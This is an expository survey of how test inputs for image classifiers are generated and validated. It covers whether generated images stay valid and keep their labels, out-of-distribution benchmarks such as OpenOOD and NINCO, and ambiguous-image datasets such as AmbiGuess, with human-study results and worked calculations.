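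HyNeA has drawbacks that these figures don't measure. It needs full access to the classifier's gradients, and the user must choose a learning rate, which controls the size of each update. Very low rates took up to 20 minutes per image, and high rates visibly damaged the images. HyNeA also starts from a generated image instead of a labelled photograph, so the expected class depends on whether the diffusion model produced the class it was instructed to and whether the classifier under test agrees.

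Weissl and colleagues asked people whether a sample of the generated pictures from the ImageNet task still showed the original object, and received 20 valid responses. On average, the respondents saw the original class in 79% of HyNeA's pictures, 46% of GIFTbench's and 29% of Mimicry's. By that estimate, about one in five of HyNeA's apparent failures, and most of those from the other two generators, may not be classifier errors.

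## Are generated inputs valid, and do they keep their labels?

The generators in the previous section treat an altered image as having the same label as its seed. If the alteration changes the correct label, a reported failure may be a false alarm. Researchers have studied how often this happens by asking people what generated images show, and they have built validators, which are programs meant to filter out invalid images.

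### Three separate properties

An image is valid if an expert could label it, even if it looks unrealistic or no longer has its seed's label, as examples from Riccio and Tonella's study show. DeepJanus turned photographs of house numbers into black-and-white outlines. People could still read a digit in many of them, so those images were valid but unrealistic. SINVAD turned a 5 into a realistic house number showing a 1, which was valid but had lost its seed's label. One of SINVAD's ImageNet images was a patchwork of textures with no recognisable object, so it was invalid even though its details resembled those of real photographs.

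The realism of a generated image affects how likely the network is to receive such an image in use, but it does not determine whether a reported failure is real.

### How DAIV and SelfOracle judge validity

The two main validators, DAIV and SelfOracle, are variational autoencoders (VAEs) trained on the same images as the network under test. A VAE usually reconstructs images like those it was trained on more accurately than unfamiliar ones. Each validator scores the quality of the reconstruction and uses a threshold to separate valid inputs from invalid ones.

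DAIV, short for distribution-aware input validation, comes from Dola, Dwyer and Soffa (2021), in *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models*. Its decoder outputs a mean μ and a spread σ for every pixel instead of a single value. The score is the average probability of the original image x under L such reconstructions:

p(x) = (1/L) Σₗ p(x | μₗ, σₗ)

To set the threshold, the tester needs an anomaly dataset, which has images of the same size but shows entirely different things. For MNIST digits, Dola and colleagues used the clothing pictures of Fashion-MNIST. DAIV tries many thresholds and keeps the one with the highest F-measure:

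F = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of accepted images that are digits, and recall is the share of digits that the validator accepts. Suppose the tester has 1,000 digits and 1,000 garments. A loose threshold that accepts 990 digits and 90 garments has an F-measure of 0.95. A stricter one that accepts 960 digits and 5 garments has an F-measure of 0.98, so DAIV uses it.

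On the real data, the best threshold reached 0.99 for MNIST and 0.94 for SVHN, a collection of digits cropped from photographs of house numbers. The anomaly dataset for SVHN was CIFAR-10, which contains images of objects. These scores are high partly because telling a digit from a shirt is much easier than telling a damaged but readable digit from an unreadable one.

SelfOracle, which Stocco and colleagues introduced in 2020 for self-driving cars, needs no anomaly dataset. It measures the reconstruction error E on the training images, fits a Gamma distribution (a skewed curve for positive numbers) to these errors, and lets the tester choose a false-alarm rate ε. The threshold θ is the value that satisfies

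P(E > θ) = ε

For example, if the errors average 10 and the fitted curve has a shape parameter of 2, a false-alarm rate of 1% puts the threshold at 33. A rate of 0.01%, which Riccio and Tonella used, puts it at 59. A lower rate rejects fewer ordinary images but accepts a larger number of strange ones.

Both validators measure how closely an image resembles the training data. They don't determine which class it shows, so they can't detect that a 5 has become a 1.

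### Invalid inputs can inflate coverage

Dola and colleagues applied their validator to images from DeepXplore, DLFuzz and DeepConcolic, a generator that uses symbolic reasoning about the network to activate chosen neurons. Across four MNIST networks and four SVHN networks, the validator classified an average of 42% of the images as invalid. The share depended heavily on the type of change. On MNIST, the invalid share was above 90% when DeepXplore altered one small rectangle and below 1% when it added tiny black patches. The invalid share for DeepConcolic was 100%.

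The invalid images raised neuron coverage. In one network with 52 neurons, the first 100 valid images from DeepXplore activated 36 neurons (69%), and adding the first 100 invalid images raised this to 42 (81%). A tester targeting neuron coverage would therefore have a reason to keep the invalid images.

Dola and colleagues found that invalid images achieved at least as much coverage as valid ones in 72% of cases across four coverage criteria. This figure includes DeepConcolic, which produced no valid images. Without it, the figure calculated from their tables is about 60%, including some ties at zero. Coverage still fails to separate valid from invalid images, but the invalid ones have a smaller advantage than the 72% figure implies.

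The 42% also depends on the validator. The VAE rejected between 36% and 46% of DLFuzz's MNIST images for three of the networks and almost none for the fourth. Dola and colleagues then replaced the VAE with PixelCNN++, a model that estimates an image's probability pixel by pixel, and it rejected all of the images. Yet DLFuzz's inventors had found that every image they inspected still showed its original class. "Invalid" in these results means unlike the training data, and only people can judge whether the images were unreadable.

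### Riccio and Tonella's comparison with human judgement

Riccio and Tonella asked 220 people recruited through a crowdsourcing website to judge generated images. They ran five generators on MNIST and SVHN and collected 100 misclassified images from each. On ImageNet, they ran all the generators except DeepJanus and collected 20 from each. Two people labelled each image by choosing a class or an option for invalid images. Each survey included one trivially easy image to catch careless answers.

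The figures for people in the table leave out images on which the two assessors disagreed.

| Dataset | Generator | Accepted by DAIV (%) | Accepted by SelfOracle (%) | Valid according to people (%) | Valid images that kept their label (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | DeepXplore | 35 | 35 | 81 | 92 |
| MNIST | DLFuzz | 37 | 85 | 100 | 99 |
| MNIST | SINVAD | 97 | 100 | 100 | 58 |
| MNIST | Feature Perturbations | 90 | 100 | 99 | 54 |
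| MNIST | DeepJanus | 97 | 100 | 100 | 93 |
| SVHN | DeepXplore | 51 | 99 | 77 | 79 |
| SVHN | DLFuzz | 100 | 100 | 96 | 50 |
| SVHN | SINVAD | 100 | 100 | 90 | 9 |
| SVHN | Feature Perturbations | 99 | 100 | 81 | 46 |
| SVHN | DeepJanus | 0 | 1 | 61 | 9 |
| ImageNet | DeepXplore | 100 | 100 | 90 | 94 |
| ImageNet | DLFuzz | 100 | 100 | 100 | 95 |
| ImageNet | SINVAD | 100 | 100 | 60 | 83 |
| ImageNet | Feature Perturbations | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

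On average, the validators accepted 84% of the images and agreed with people on 78%. People judged 96% of the MNIST images, 81% of the SVHN images and 88% of the ImageNet images valid, so a program that accepted every image would have agreed with them 88% of the time on average. Riccio and Tonella call the validators' agreement with people a good match, but neither validator did better than that program on any of the three datasets.

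The validators do worse at catching invalid images, which is their purpose. The assessors agreed that 95 images were invalid. DAIV rejected 40 of these and SelfOracle 29, but most of those were house numbers generated by DeepJanus, and the validators rejected almost all of DeepJanus's house numbers, whether or not people could read them. Of the other 65 invalid images, DAIV caught 10 and SelfOracle none.

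DeepXplore's MNIST images show how a validator can be wrong in both directions. DeepXplore often lightened the black background of the original digits. People could still read the digits, but the validators' VAEs had been trained only on black backgrounds and reconstructed these images badly. DAIV rejected 65 of the 75 images that people called valid, and SelfOracle rejected 60. Both accepted all 18 images that people called invalid. DeepXplore's lighting change had turned some seeds almost completely black or white, and a nearly uniform image may be easy to reconstruct.

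On ImageNet, the validators accepted every image, including all of SINVAD's. The training photographs contain so many textures and edges that a VAE trained on them can reconstruct almost anything, even a picture that makes no sense as a whole. DAIV's anomaly dataset for this task, photographs of celebrities' faces, did not help because the faces share so many features with other photographs that no threshold separated the two collections well.

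### Valid images with the wrong label

People's answers also showed how often the valid images had kept their labels. On SVHN, the five generators averaged only 38%, with rates from 9% for SINVAD and DeepJanus to 79% for DeepXplore. SINVAD's images were mostly convincing house numbers, but they usually showed a different number from the seed. A perfect validator would have accepted them, and the tester would have recorded about nine false alarms for every ten valid images.

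Some of these apparent label changes may have come from assessors misreading the images. SVHN images are small and blurry, often include parts of neighbouring digits, and the two assessors agreed on the validity of only 68% to 76% of the images from each generator. DLFuzz makes slight pixel changes and kept 99% of its labels on MNIST but 50% on SVHN, which suggests that the quality of the original SVHN photographs contributed to the apparent label changes.

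The pattern is clearer on MNIST, where generators that changed pixels or pen strokes preserved more than 90% of labels, while the two that searched a generative model's latent space preserved little more than half. Moving through latent space can turn a digit into a different but still plausible one.

Every MNIST and SVHN image in the study was meant to show a 5, and every ImageNet image a pizza, so the results may differ for other classes. SINVAD's 60% validity on ImageNet is based on only ten images, six of them valid, because the assessors disagreed about ten others. With a sample that small, the true share could plausibly be between about 30% and 80%. Leaving out disagreements also removes the most doubtful images, which probably makes the generators look better than they are.

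### How many failures survive a human check

Maryam and colleagues repeated the human check on a larger scale for their comparison of VAEs, GANs and diffusion models. They gave each model 100 seeds for each of five tasks, ran the same genetic search with a low and a high initial step size, and showed the resulting failures to 364 people, with two people assessing each image. They did not use automated validators because of the weaknesses Riccio and Tonella had found.

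Each cell in the table gives three counts for the high step: the number of misclassified images, the number of these that people judged valid, and the number of valid ones that kept their label.

| Task | VAE | GAN | Diffusion model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99 → 73 → 36 | 96 → 67 → 42 | 87 → 35 → 12 |
| SVHN | 66 → 26 → 8 | 83 → 30 → 15 | 95 → 22 → 4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 39 → 12 → 4 | 69 → 22 → 5 | 87 → 54 → 37 |
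| ImageNet, teddy bear | 14 → 14 → 9 | 85 → 71 → 23 | 87 → 82 → 46 |
| ImageNet, pizza | 25 → 20 → 15 | 99 → 86 → 44 | 73 → 73 → 63 |

On MNIST, the VAE search appeared to succeed for every usable seed, but people confirmed only 36 of its 99 failures. The diffusion model did far better on pizzas, where all 73 failures were valid and 63 kept their label. Across all 15 combinations, people confirmed 363 of 1,104 failures, or 33%. The unconfirmed failures include images on which the assessors disagreed as well as definite false alarms.

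The best model depends on the task. Diffusion did best on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet but worst on the digits, perhaps because Maryam and colleagues had adapted a model originally trained on colour pictures. They write that diffusion preserved up to 32 times as many labels as the GAN on CIFAR-10, but their table shows 37 against 5, about seven times as many.

They found no clear evidence that larger steps harm validity or labels, and the totals are mostly consistent with this. The larger step produced more confirmed failures than the smaller one (363 against 271), although a slightly smaller share of its failures were confirmed (33% against 38%). Individual cases varied more. With the diffusion model on SVHN, the larger step cut confirmed failures from 15 to 4.

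The GAN's pizza results also show that 20 images can establish little. In Riccio and Tonella's study, Feature Perturbations used a large GAN called BigGAN, and all 20 of its pizza images were valid and kept their label. Maryam and colleagues also used BigGAN, but with a different search and classifier, and people confirmed only 44 of 99 pizza images.

Only the VAE started from labelled images. No person checked the seeds that the GAN and the diffusion model created, so, as with HyNeA, some labels may have been wrong from the start.

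### Better validators and tighter generators

Other kinds of validator might avoid the weaknesses of VAEs. *Enhancing Valid Test Input Generation with Distribution Awareness for Deep Neural Networks* (Zhang, Keung and colleagues, 2024) compares DAIV with three alternatives on MNIST and on road images from the Udacity self-driving dataset. The researchers generated test images with SINVAD, DLFuzz and three versions of DeepXplore, starting from 100 seeds on each dataset. Four volunteers judged the images, with a third opinion where two disagreed.

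| Validator | What it measures | Agreement with people on MNIST (%) | Agreement on road images (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAIV | Quality of the reconstruction | 51 | 60 |
| PixelCNN++ | Estimated probability of the pixels | 49 | 62 |
| DeepKNN | Distance to the 50th or 100th nearest training image, in a network's internal representation | 72 | 72 |
| DeepSVDD | Distance from the centre of a sphere fitted around the training images, in a network's internal representation | 69 | 77 |
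| Accepting every image | Nothing | 84 | 75 |

The last row follows from the share of images that people judged valid. Distance-based validators clearly did better than the others, but only DeepSVDD on the road images beat a program that accepts everything, and by just two points.

SINVAD's road images were the hardest case. The volunteers rejected all 100 because they were too blurred, while DAIV and DeepSVDD accepted all of them and DeepKNN accepted 99. PixelCNN++ rejected 75. DAIV probably failed because SINVAD generates its images with a VAE, and DAIV's own VAE can easily reconstruct such images. Zhang and colleagues asked the volunteers whether a camera could plausibly have captured each road scene, which is closer to a test of realism than of validity.

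Human judgements of validity also vary between studies. Assessors judged 100% of SINVAD's MNIST images valid in Riccio and Tonella's study but only 52% in this one. The studies used different classifiers, assessors and ways of handling disagreements, so a validity rate from one study does not reliably predict the rate in another.

Some researchers build the validator into the search. Dola and colleagues added the VAE's score to DeepXplore's objective, which pushed images towards the training data as the search changed them. This produced more than five times as many valid MNIST images, but they measured validity with the same VAE. Zhang and colleagues tried a similar approach, had people judge validity, and found much smaller gains. The largest increase was from 75% to 85%, for road images with altered lighting. Most of the other sets were already above 90%, so they had little room to improve.

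A generator can also avoid the stranger parts of latent space. Merabishvili, Weißl and Stocco (2026), in *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation*, tested truncation, which moves a GAN's latent vector w towards the average vector w̄:

w′ = w̄ + ψ(w − w̄)

Setting ψ to 1 changes nothing, and smaller values give more typical images. If one number in the vector is 7 and its average is 2, setting ψ to 0.6 moves it to 5. On MNIST, people accepted 44% of the images without truncation, 80% at ψ = 0.6, and 68% at ψ = 0.5. The accepted images also became more alike, with their average perceptual difference falling from 0.19 to 0.15.

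These percentages come from 25 images per setting and two assessors, so the improvement was from 11 images to 20 on MNIST and from 13 to 17 on CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 improvement could easily be chance. Merabishvili and colleagues asked whether each image was a valid example of its source class, so their "validity" includes label preservation and is stricter than Riccio and Tonella's. They also tried lowering ψ separately for each seed until the image passed an automatic check. On MNIST this gave 15 accepted images from 161 seeds, compared with 20 from 455 seeds at ψ = 0.6.

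Recent validators rely more on human judgement. To limit manual work, *Test Input Validation for Vision based DL Systems* (2025) uses active learning, in which a program selects the images that a person should label. *DeepNaqqal* (Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) presents a validator designed to match human judgement. According to *VLTest* (Duan, Lin and Yang, 2026), this validator predicts validity but does not address whether the expected answer has changed.

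VLTest tests vision-language models, which respond to an image and a text together. Keeping the label is harder here, because an edit to the image and an edit to the question can each preserve the correct answer alone but change it when combined. VLTest uses a separate model as a judge. The judge first checks whether the original answer still holds, without access to the tested model's response, and only then checks whether the response is wrong. It rejected 18% of the apparent failures. Duan and colleagues had people check a sample of the failures it confirmed, and they agreed with 89% to 95% of them, depending on the task.

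### What a wrong label does to the measurements

Even a small share of changed labels can dominate a list of failures. Suppose that a network's true error rate on a set of valid generated images is e, and that a share c of the images have changed class. The tester counts the network's real errors, and also counts every correct prediction on a changed image as a failure. Ignoring the rare wrong prediction that happens to match the old label, the measured failure rate is

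c + (1 − c) · e

If a network has a true error rate of 5% and generation changes the labels of 10% of 1,000 images, the tester counts 145 failures, of which 50 are real and 95 are false alarms. For a better network with a true error rate of 1%, the count is 109, of which 99 are false alarms. The share of false alarms therefore rises as the network improves. This is consistent with a result Riccio and Tonella cite from their own earlier work, that failing inputs were more likely to be invalid when they came from testing a high-quality network. Searching for failures makes the problem worse, because changing what an image shows reliably changes a good network's prediction.

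Wrong labels also distort the evaluation of a detector. Suppose a detector rejects 80% of the first network's real errors and 10% of its correct predictions. Of the 145 counted failures, it rejects 40 real errors and about 10 false alarms. The tester therefore measures a detection rate of 34% instead of 80%, because the false alarms that the detector correctly accepts are counted as missed errors.

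The AUROC for separating failures from correct predictions falls as well. If a share f of the counted failures are false alarms, and their scores look like those of other correct predictions, a true AUROC of A becomes

(1 − f) · A + f / 2

With f = 95/145, an AUROC of 0.90 falls to 0.64.

The error can also favour the detector, because a search that stops near the decision boundary leaves uncertainty high even on false alarms. If the detector rejected 85 of the 95 false alarms, its measured detection rate would be 86%, and most of its apparent successes would be rejections of correct predictions. The direction of the error depends on the generator and the detector, so the error can change which of two detectors scores higher.

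Filtering the images with a validator can add another bias, because many validators are also detectors. If a tester removes every image that SelfOracle rejects and then evaluates SelfOracle on the rest at the same threshold, SelfOracle will flag none of them. Other detectors based on reconstruction would probably detect less too, while a softmax detector might not be affected.

Human checks avoid this circularity, and checking a random sample is enough to correct a failure rate. If people confirm 36 of 100 randomly chosen failures, the true share of failures that are real is probably between 27% and 46%. Comparing detectors takes more work, because each detector's result depends on which images have the wrong label. The safest comparison uses only images whose labels people have checked.

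## How are out-of-distribution, invalid and ambiguous test sets made?

When a generator alters a labelled image, the original label may no longer be correct. A tester who only needs inputs that a detector should reject can avoid this risk by using existing images that belong to none of the classifier's classes. Ambiguous images are harder to obtain because each must plausibly belong to at least two classes.

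### Borrowing another dataset

The easiest test to set up feeds images from one dataset to a classifier trained on another. MNIST's digits and Fashion-MNIST's garments suit this well because both are greyscale images of 28 × 28 pixels, so they need no conversion. Weiss and colleagues used each dataset as the invalid test set for the other. The method remains common. *Uncertainty Estimation by Flexible Evidential Deep Learning* (2025), for example, tests a digit classifier on Fashion-MNIST.

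An out-of-distribution test set taken from another dataset can be too easy, because the two datasets differ in ways unrelated to their classes. A digit is a few thin strokes on black, while a coat fills much of the image with grey. A detector that only counted bright pixels could separate many garments from digits, but it would miss handwritten letters with similar strokes to the digits.

The difficulty also depends on which dataset is used for training and which for testing. In Weiss and colleagues' experiments, an autoencoder trained on digits separated garments from digits almost perfectly (AUROC 1.00), but one trained on garments did no better than chance on digits (0.49). They suggest that an autoencoder that has learned to reconstruct detailed images can also reconstruct simple ones. A paper that reported only the first result would overstate how well this detector works.

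Yang, Wang and colleagues (2022) note in *OpenOOD* that detectors had already passed 99% on some benchmarks, leaving almost no room to compare them. Some images taken from other datasets also contain obvious processing artefacts that make them easy to detect.

Researchers in a related field, open-set recognition, avoid differences in style by splitting one dataset. They might train a classifier on six of the ten digits and test it on the other four, then repeat this with other splits. All the images have the same background and pen strokes, so the detector has to respond to shape. But the tester must train a separate classifier for each split and cannot use this method on a classifier already trained on all ten digits.

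### Near and far shifts

Yang and colleagues built OpenOOD, a shared collection of test sets and detector code, to make results comparable. They divided the borrowed datasets into near datasets, which contain new classes but look similar to the training images, and far datasets, which also differ clearly in style. In *OpenOOD v1.5*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) revised the groups and extended the tests on ImageNet.

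| Classifier's training data | Near test sets | Far test sets |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10, Tiny ImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 |
| ImageNet, all 1,000 classes or 200 of them | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, Textures, OpenImage-O |

Out-of-distribution test sets labelled "near" are not always harder to detect than those labelled "far". The first version of OpenOOD counted Fashion-MNIST as near to MNIST because their backgrounds are similar. On CIFAR-100, using the largest softmax value as the detector gave an AUROC of 0.80 on the near sets and 0.78 on the far ones, so the far images were slightly harder to detect.

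For ImageNet, Zhang and colleagues grouped the datasets into "near" and "far" by how well detectors performed on them, because its 1,000 classes are too varied to give an obvious boundary between similar and dissimilar content. The near sets are therefore harder by construction, and a low score on them is not evidence that similarity caused the difficulty. The grouping also changed between versions: the far sets were Textures, MNIST and SVHN in 2022, and by 2023 they included iNaturalist and OpenImage-O. Comparing scores on named datasets is therefore safer than comparing "near" and "far" averages from different years.

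OpenOOD v1.5 also uses separate classes of outliers for training, tuning and testing detectors. Some detectors train on examples of outliers, and many have settings that a developer must tune. In the first version of OpenOOD, some classes appeared among both the training and test outliers, so a detector could learn to recognise them. In v1.5, the training outliers for CIFAR come from the 800 ImageNet classes that are not in Tiny ImageNet, minus 203 that are related to CIFAR's classes, which leaves 597.

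*OpenMIBOOD* (2025) applies this design to medical images. *Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection* (2026) adds an "extreme" group to benchmarks that lack one. It notes that some detectors still perform poorly on these images, which researchers often assume are the easiest to detect.

### Changed classes and changed appearance

In most of these benchmarks, an out-of-distribution image is one that shows none of the classifier's classes. Such an image is also invalid in the sense defined earlier, since no label from the task fits it. Researchers call this change of class a semantic shift. In a covariate shift, the class stays the same but its appearance changes, as in a blurred photograph or a painting of a dog.

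In OpenOOD's full-spectrum tests, the detector should accept images with a covariate shift. Zhang and colleagues supplement the ordinary ImageNet photographs with 10,000 corrupted images from ImageNet-C, the renditions in ImageNet-R, and the newly collected photographs in ImageNetV2. They argue that a good system should recognise a blurry dog as a dog. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Feature Construction in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) argues instead that a detector should flag such images because they can make the network's output unreliable.

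Neither rule suits a detector meant to catch the network's mistakes. Requiring a detector to flag every altered image, as with MNIST-C, penalises it for accepting altered images that the network classifies correctly. The full-spectrum rule penalises it for rejecting altered images that the network misclassifies. *OODBench* (2026), a benchmark for vision-language models, describes a gradual move in research towards detecting misclassified images.

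### Contaminated test sets

A borrowed test set works only if it contains none of the classifier's classes. This is easy to guarantee for ten digits but harder for ImageNet, whose 1,000 classes cover many everyday objects. For *In or Out?*, Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023) inspected 400 random images from each of the popular out-of-distribution test sets for ImageNet and counted those that showed an ImageNet class.

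| Test set | Images showing an ImageNet class (%) |
|---|---|
| Places | 59.5 |
| Species | 57.0 |
| SSB-easy | 53.4 |
| SSB-hard | 41.6 |
| Textures | 25.6 |
| ImageNet-O | 20.2 |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9 |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5 |

Some overlaps come from the class names. Places includes hayfields, for instance, and "hay" is an ImageNet class. Others are accidental, such as a zebra among the "striped" textures or an aeroplane in a picture of the sky.

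Contamination of an out-of-distribution test set with in-distribution objects penalises better models. One picture showed a flying fox, which is not an ImageNet class, but the background contained oranges, which are an ImageNet class. A strong classifier confidently recognised the oranges, and this counted as a missed outlier. A weaker one guessed "squirrel monkey" with low confidence, so its rejection of the picture counted as a success.

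This contamination can lower AUROC considerably. If a detector separates real outliers perfectly but scores the contaminated images like any other ImageNet image, its AUROC on SSB-hard will be 0.584 × 1 + 0.416 × 0.5 = 0.79. This ceiling depends on Bitterwolf and colleagues' strict definition, which counts a picture as in-distribution if an ImageNet object appears anywhere in it. A user who cares only about the main subject might want the detector to reject the flying fox.

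Bitterwolf and colleagues built a replacement, NINCO, with 5,879 images in 64 classes. They inspected every image themselves, with a classifier's top five predictions on screen to remind them of possible ImageNet classes, and left out doubtful cases. They also excluded Sumatran orangutans, because the ImageNet class lists "orangutan" as one of its names even though its scientific name covers only the Bornean species.

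Older test sets are still used alongside NINCO. OpenOOD v1.5 pairs NINCO with SSB-hard, so half the weight in near-shift averages for ImageNet still goes to SSB-hard, where about two in five images may be mislabelled. *Mitigating Simplicity Bias in OOD Detection through Object Co-occurrence Analysis* (2026) reports results on SSB-hard, Textures and NINCO.

ImageNet has the reverse problem, because some of its supposedly nominal test images show none of its classes. Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026), in *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, built a test set from these errors. From the 50,000 validation images, they took 2,597 to which an earlier relabelling project had assigned no class. Two annotators judged each image independently, using a language model's description, a reverse image search and examples of similar classes. A third joined them to settle disagreements. They found 655 true outliers, including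 an image of a Denison barb, a small fish, labelled "electric ray". Another 962 images did show an ImageNet class, and the annotators could not settle the remaining 980.

These outliers come from the same collection process as the nominal images, so a detector can't rely on a difference in photographic style. They are also difficult by design, since each had already misled a human labeller. When Rozumnyi and colleagues set each detector to accept 95% of nominal images, even the best combination of classifier and detector accepted 51% of the outliers. But most of the outliers show things closely related to ImageNet classes, so this result is a poor estimate of how often a detector would miss an ordinary unfamiliar object.

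Even careful labelling leaves errors. The relabelling project had marked 474 of the candidate images as showing no ImageNet class, but Rozumnyi and colleagues' annotators found one in 197 of them.

### Why ambiguous images are scarce

Ordinary datasets contain few truly ambiguous images, and a network's uncertainty is not a reliable way to find them. Weiss and colleagues ran a classifier on the 10,000 MNIST test digits and examined the 300 with the highest softmax entropy. They judged only 18 to be possibly ambiguous. Some of the other 282 were invalid, and others were clear digits that were difficult for the classifier. The search could have missed ambiguous digits with low entropy, but 18 images are too few to test a detector properly.

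The 282 rejected images also show why a tester can't just collect inputs near a network's decision boundary to get ambiguous ones. The boundary may differ between networks. If it runs through a region of clear 7s, the network will be uncertain about images that any person can read, and adding those images to the training data should help. *Bayes-TrEx* (2020) searches for images for which a given classifier assigns similar probabilities to several classes. When it searched for digits with equal probabilities for all ten classes, which is the highest possible uncertainty, the results were very blurry and unrealistic, and a person might call them invalid.

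### AmbiguousMNIST and the circularity objection

Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, made the first widely used ambiguous set, AmbiguousMNIST. They encoded two digits with a variational autoencoder, blended the two latent vectors and decoded the result. They then sampled labels from the softmax values of an ensemble of digit classifiers. They discarded "junk" images with high mutual information, a measure of disagreement within the ensemble, and selected from the rest to cover a wide range of softmax entropy.

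To see how this filter works, suppose two networks classify two images. For the first image, both networks give "1" and "7" a probability of 0.5 each. For the second, one network gives "1" a probability of 1 and the other gives "7" a probability of 1. The average prediction is the same for both images, so a detector that uses the entropy of the average gives them equal scores. Mutual information is zero for the first image and high for the second, so the filter keeps the first and discards the second.

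This filter is why Weiss and colleagues charge circularity. A detector based on mutual information will tend to give the remaining images low scores, because the filter removed those with high scores. A detector based on entropy may have an advantage, because the images were selected partly by entropy.

Mukhoti and colleagues then discarded the ensemble and found that newly trained networks of other designs also had high entropy on the images. This makes it less likely that the ambiguity was specific to one set of networks, but the selection still favors one kind of score. The filter was reasonable for separating ambiguity from unfamiliarity, which was their purpose, since high disagreement is a common sign of unfamiliarity. It becomes a problem when the same images are used as a neutral test of whether such scores work.

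### AmbiGuess, step by step

Weiss and colleagues designed a generator, AmbiGuess, to use neither the classifier under test nor a detector's score. It works on two classes at a time because, in a latent space shared by all ten digits, a path from the 0s to the 7s may pass through the 4s, and an image from the middle of that path would be a clear 4.

1. Choose two classes and train an autoencoder on their images alone. Its latent space has only two dimensions, so each image becomes a point on a plane.
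2. Push the classes apart during training. A third network, the discriminator, learns to distinguish encoded images from points drawn from two bell-shaped distributions, one per class, and the encoder learns to fool it. If the distributions are centred on (−3, 0) and (3, 0), few training images end up near (0, 0).
3. Discard the autoencoder if the discriminator can still tell encoded images from drawn points, or if it assigns the right class to fewer than 90% of ordinary images.
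4. Divide the area between the clusters into a grid, and use the discriminator to label the centre of each cell. Ignore cells whose two class probabilities differ by more than a limit δ.
5. Weight each remaining cell by the size of the decoder's gradient at its centre, which measures how quickly the image changes as the point moves.
6. Choose cells at random according to these weights, pick a random point in each, and decode it into an image.
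7. Label every new image, and discard it if its two probabilities differ by more than δ.

The labels come from the discriminator's outputs D for the two classes, scaled to add up to 1:

P(c₁ | z) = D(z, c₁) / (D(z, c₁) + D(z, c₂))

Here z is the latent point. If the discriminator outputs 0.3 for "0" and 0.2 for "7", the label is 60% "0" and 40% "7". These probabilities differ by 0.2, which is within the limit of 0.25 that Weiss and colleagues set for test images. Outputs of 0.34 and 0.16 give probabilities of 68% and 32%. These differ by 0.36, which meets only the looser limit of 0.4 for training images.

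The gradient weights make the images more varied. A cell with a gradient of 6 is three times as likely to supply an image as one with a gradient of 2. Uniform sampling would produce many near-copies in parts of the plane where a long move barely changes the image.

Weiss and colleagues trained 20 autoencoders for each of the 45 pairs of classes and produced 20,000 training and 10,000 test images for both MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. ImageNet has 499,500 pairs of classes, so they recommend using only pairs that could plausibly be confused, such as a pick-up truck and an SUV.

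The circularity objection still applies to AmbiGuess, though less strongly. Its final filter uses the difference between two class probabilities, and one of the detectors that Weiss and colleagues later tested uses the difference between the two largest softmax values. The probabilities come from different networks, so the link between filter and detector is much looser than in AmbiguousMNIST.

### Are the generated images ambiguous?

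Weiss and colleagues checked the images by training four kinds of network and measuring three accuracies. Top-1 accuracy is ordinary accuracy, which should be close to 0.5 if two labels are about equally likely. Top-2 accuracy counts a prediction as correct if the true label is among the two classes the network ranks highest. Top-pair accuracy counts it as correct only if those two classes are the two intended ones.

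| Test images | Training images | Top-1 | Top-2 | Top-pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AmbiGuess, digits | Ordinary and AmbiGuess | 0.53 | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| AmbiGuess, digits | Ordinary only | 0.42 | 0.64 | 0.32 |
| AmbiguousMNIST | Ordinary and AmbiguousMNIST | 0.72 | 0.91 | – |
| AmbiguousMNIST | Ordinary only | 0.65 | 0.85 | – |
| AmbiGuess, garments | Ordinary and AmbiGuess | 0.51 | 0.94 | 0.87 |
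| AmbiGuess, garments | Ordinary only | 0.32 | 0.49 | 0.14 |

Weiss and colleagues could not calculate a top-pair accuracy for AmbiguousMNIST, because 37% of its images are labelled with only one class. They conclude that AmbiGuess is clearly better, and results from networks trained on ambiguous images support this.

The networks trained only on ordinary digits included the true label in their top two predictions for 85% of AmbiguousMNIST images but only 64% of AmbiGuess images. Weiss and colleagues expected lower scores here because the images are unfamiliar to such networks as well as ambiguous. They added AmbiGuess images to the training data to remove the unfamiliarity, which is sensible for testing whether a detector responds to ambiguity alone. But the 0.95 then shows only that networks can learn AmbiGuess's labels from 20,000 examples. A person might not see the same two digits in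 the images.

Their entropy figures have a similar weakness. The average was 1.22 for AmbiGuess's digits and 0.88 for AmbiguousMNIST, and they count the higher average in AmbiGuess's favour. An even split between two classes has an entropy of 1 with base-2 logarithms or 0.69 with natural logarithms, so an average of 1.22 means that the networks also gave some probability to other digits.

Weiss and colleagues inspected 300 random images from each dataset. They found few bad digits, though one was a clear 0 containing a barely visible line that the discriminator had classified as a 1. Fashion-MNIST was harder, because most pairs of garments have no realistic intermediate form. Many of its images are overlays, such as a shoe on top of a bag, which may confuse a person but are unlikely to appear in real photographs. Weiss and colleagues did not run a human study, and both datasets contain only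 small greyscale images.

### Labels from many people

The most direct evidence of ambiguity is disagreement between people. In *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration*, Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (2026) had about six people judge each of roughly 2,500 AmbiguousMNIST images, answering "yes", "no" or "unsure" for every digit from 0 to 9. The annotators disagreed on 80.5% of the images, so most of these images are ambiguous to people. But the most popular human label differed from the original top label for about a third of them, which makes the generated probabilities unreliable. Pavlovic and colleagues deliberately included many difficult images, so these shares may not hold for the whole set. They also found 1,392 exact duplicates among 12,000 images.

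They also considered AmbiGuess but did not have people label it. Most of its images looked to them like half of one digit's pixels combined with half of another's, unlike naturally ambiguous handwriting. They found overlap between its training and test images, which could have raised the accuracy of networks trained on AmbiGuess.

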